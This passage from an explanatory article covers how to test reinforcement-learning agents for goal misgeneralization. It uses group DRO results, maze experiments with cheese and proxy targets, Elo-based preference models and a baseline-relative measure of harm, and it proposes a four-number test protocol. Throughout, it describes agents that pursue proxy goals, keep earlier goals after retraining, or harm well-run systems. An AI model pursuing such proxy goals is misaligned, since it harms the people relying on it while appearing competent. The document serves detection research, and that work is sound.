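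Sagawa and colleagues use groups because a large ball around the training distribution contains implausible distributions, which can make a classifier too pessimistic. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so examples from those groups change the classifier more. Training takes about as long as usual.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

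A large neural network can fit every training example. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. In CelebA, the ordinary classifier and the group DRO classifier both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% accuracy in their worst group on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data so closely. One method adds a penalty for large parameters, and they made this penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual. Another ends training early. The table shows accuracy on new examples in the worst group. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

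| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

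Regularization alone lowered the ordinary image classifiers' accuracy on their worst group. A network that cannot fit all its training data makes some errors, and errors in a small group add little to the average loss. Group DRO gives those errors more weight. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Adding a term proportional to 1/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

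A simpler method trains on all groups equally often. It came close to group DRO in the two image tasks, but scored 64.8% on the worst group of MultiNLI, slightly below ordinary training. It doesn't adjust for how hard each group is to learn.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature such as the background. An agent's shortcut is a reward function that it appears to pursue, so the shortcut can affect a whole sequence of actions. The classifier results still matter for testing agents, because perfect accuracy on the training examples of every group did not prevent failures on new examples. Similarly, an agent's low regret in its training levels may be weak evidence that it will have low regret in new levels of the same kind.

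### Crossing the proxy with the intended target

The Waterbirds design can be adapted to agents by replacing the kind of bird with the position of the intended target, and the background with the position of the proxy target. Suppose a maze has a left and a right room, and a piece of cheese and a dish can each be in either room. The agent should find the cheese, and reaching either object ends the episode. During training, the cheese is always on the dish.

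The table shows the return of three simple policies in the four possible variants.

| Cheese | Dish | Seeks the cheese | Seeks the dish | Always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seeking the dish and always going left both give an average return of 0.5 and a lowest return of 0. A tester can distinguish the two policies only by comparing their returns on each variant, and so should keep the whole table rather than just the lowest return.

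Changes in dynamics belong on a separate axis. If the floor can be normal or slippery, the four variants become eight. A tester who moves the cheese and makes the floor slippery at once cannot tell which change caused a failure. With all eight variants, the tester can compare the same positions on both floors and different positions on the same floor.

### Why agents are harder to test

With the best settings, group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds, so a worst-group score of 60% shows a weakness that better training can largely remove. Environment variants can differ much more in difficulty, and the lowest return may come from a maze that no agent could solve because walls cut off the cheese.

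Moving the proxy can also make a level harder. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so when Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return, they treated a dish separate from the cheese as an obstacle. A dish in a narrow corridor can make the cheese unreachable even for an agent that pursues only the cheese.

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, an agent makes many decisions in a row, so small errors add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck at each step, it completes about 90% of 10-step routes but only about 60% of 50-step routes. Moving the cheese further away therefore lowers the agent's score even if it has learned the right goal, so a fair comparison uses routes of similar length.

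An agent can also reach the intended target by accident, as in CoinRun, so levels are most informative when the routes to the two targets separate early.

Finally, nobody can list every possible proxy, and testing every combination of just ten two-valued features would take 1,024 variants. Detecting a wrong goal takes fewer, because one variant can separate the intended target from several suspected proxies at once. If a competent agent fails on that variant, the tester can use others to identify which proxy it follows. But this does not help with proxies that nobody suspects. Sagawa and colleagues found signs that group DRO still works when the groups are somewhat inaccurate, but they leave changes outside the chosen groups to future work.

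### A test protocol

These difficulties suggest recording four numbers for each variant, using levels the agent has not trained on:

1. **Intended return** is what the agent earns under the reward the designer wants it to pursue.
2. **Proxy return** is what the same behaviour would earn if the suspected proxy were the reward. The agent never trains on this reward.
3. **Best achievable return** is the most that any policy could earn. The tester can calculate it with a path-finding algorithm or estimate it by training a separate agent on the variant.
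4. **Competence on ordinary levels** is the agent's return when the proxy and the intended target coincide, with the same dynamics and similar route lengths.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar reference for the best achievable return. Some of their test levels were unsolvable, so they used the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

The following table shows constructed results for one agent in the maze with cheese and a dish, ignoring the discount factor.

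| Variant | Best achievable return | Intended return | Proxy return | Return on ordinary levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, normal floor | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Competent, but the goal is unknown |
| Apart, normal floor | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Wrong goal |
| Together, slippery floor | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Lost capability |
| Apart, slippery floor | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.35 | Wrong goal and lost capability |
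| Apart, cheese walled off | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Impossible level |
| Apart, new wall colour | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.95 | Unclear |

A wrong goal shows up as a low intended return where a high one is possible, together with a high proxy return and good performance on ordinary levels. If all three measures are low, the agent has probably lost capability.

Intended return is lowest in the level with the walled-off cheese, where regret is zero. Regret is nearly the same in the other three variants where the objects are apart, between 0.90 and 0.92, so we cannot use it to identify the cause of the failure.

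The agent's preference for the dish hardly changed on the slippery floor, but it reached either object much less often. The tester can measure the preference by looking only at episodes in which the agent reached an object. It chose the dish in about 89% (0.31/0.35) of these episodes on the slippery floor, compared with about 92% (0.90/0.98) on the normal floor. A low proxy return on the slippery floor therefore doesn't show that the agent no longer prefers the dish.

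The last row needs further investigation. The new wall colour has little effect on the agent when the cheese is on the dish, but when the two are apart, the agent seldom reaches either. It may be pursuing a third goal or may not recognize the two objects separately. The tester could look at where the agent goes, then add a variant to test the most likely explanation.

### Moving the cheese to every square

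A tester can move the intended target through every possible position to look for weaknesses without naming a proxy. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and created 122 levels, one for each square where the cheese could go. They ran agents trained with different methods for 512 steps in each level and plotted the average return on a map of the maze.

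More advanced training methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels generally produced agents that succeeded with more cheese positions. But the maps showed "blind spots", positions where agents trained with certain methods still failed, including some agents that did well in most of the maze. Even regret-based training did not make agents fully robust.

The pattern of failures can suggest a proxy. For example, an agent that succeeds only when the cheese is near the top-left corner may be heading for the corner. Isolated failures are harder to explain, because the sweep measured only the intended return. The agent may be pursuing something else, or it may have trouble with a particular route. The maps also cover only one wall layout and, for each method and training distribution, only one of the eight training runs.

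The lowest of many scores also tends to understate the agent's true success rate, because it partly reflects bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of 122 positions, and a tester runs four episodes at each. On average, the agent will succeed two or fewer times at about six positions, although none of them is a real weakness. The tester should repeat the test at the worst positions and judge them only by the new episodes.

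### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young combined colours and shapes much more widely in their maze experiments. They trained 298 agents, each with its own training sequence. For 190 of these agents, training also included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. The test used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a training target. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. The researchers recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps.

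They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. The probability of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the objects' scores. An object with a lead of 200 points should win about 76% of the time. These scores, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, gave the accuracy of about 90% mentioned earlier (89.7%, leaving out near-ties).

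Given this consistency, a tester could try some combinations and predict the results for many of the others. However, about one prediction in ten was wrong, and one of those could be for the variant with the worst failure. Predictions are therefore more useful for choosing what to test next than for ruling out a failure.

The agents' preferences also depended on the target. An agent trained to reach a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond mainly preferred red objects. A designer therefore cannot assume that two similar training tasks lead to the same proxy.

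### Earlier goals after later training

One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young developed a model that predicts such lasting preferences from an agent's training history.

In a simplified version of the model, an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. All weights start at zero. Training raises both of the target's weights equally until they add up to a fixed number, here 2. In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

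| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the weights for blue and diamond stay at 1 because neither feature appears in the second stage. In the third row, the agent already values red, so the red cross starts with a value of 1 and training adds only 0.5 to the weights for red and cross. This agent favours a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest target was a cross.

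The model predicts a different outcome if the old target appears in the second stage as a distractor. Training then lowers the weights of the distractor's features, and lowers them faster the more often the agent chooses it. Suppose the blue diamond has a value of 2 at the start of the second stage, while the red cross and reaching neither object have a value of 0. The agent chooses the diamond about 79% of the time, and the weights for blue and diamond at first fall almost as fast as those for red and cross rise.

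Robust training added late may therefore fail to erase a goal the agent learned earlier. Brown and Young did not use robust training in either stage, so this is an inference. The risk seems greatest if the late stage varies only the dynamics, or if the proxy is absent or in the same place as the intended target.

Timing may matter less than what the training contains. When the researchers changed their model to ignore the order of the stages, its accuracy in predicting the preferred object fell only from 87.7% to 87.1%. When they used only the last stage, accuracy fell to 77.3%. But order made a clear difference when the two targets shared a feature.

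These results come from one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence. Still, they suggest that testers should include the targets from earlier training stages, because an agent that performs well on the latest target may still have older preferences.

### How much harm the worst variant does

Regret measures how much better an agent could have done, but not whether it did harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes comparing an agent's return with the baseline value, the return if nobody deploys an agent. Performance below this value is detrimental.

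In the following constructed example, a company considers using an agent to manage three sites.

| Site | Return without the agent | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret | Loss compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large site with much to improve | 100 | 200 | 110 | 90 | None |
| Large site that already runs well | 100 | 105 | 30 | 75 | 70 |
| Small site | 10 | 15 | 12 | 3 | None |

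Return is lowest at the small site and regret is highest at the site with much to improve, but the agent made both sites better. It did harm only at the site that already ran well.

A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the no-agent baseline, but it hasn't caused a catastrophe. To measure the degree of harm, the paper introduces orthogonal value, the return from a very simple sequence of states that has no connection to human preferences. Roughly, this is the value that would remain if the world lost everything people had done to improve it. If the orthogonal value of the well-run site is 0, the agent has destroyed 70% of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal value.

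The paper argues that worst-case value is a poor reference point because it describes an agent that deliberately does as much damage as possible, whereas a misaligned agent usually causes harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. This criticism concerns the worst policy, so it is not an objection to testing an agent on its worst environment variant.

The paper defines performance as an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including the environment and the intended reward. This average can hide rare disasters. If an agent scores 70 points below the baseline in one variant out of a thousand and 1 point above it in each of the others, its average is still 0.93 points above the baseline. Comparing the agent with the baseline separately in each variant would reveal the loss.

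Like CoinRun, the maze experiments cannot show this kind of harm, because no policy can earn less than zero reward. A test for catastrophic behaviour needs environments with something valuable that the agent can destroy.
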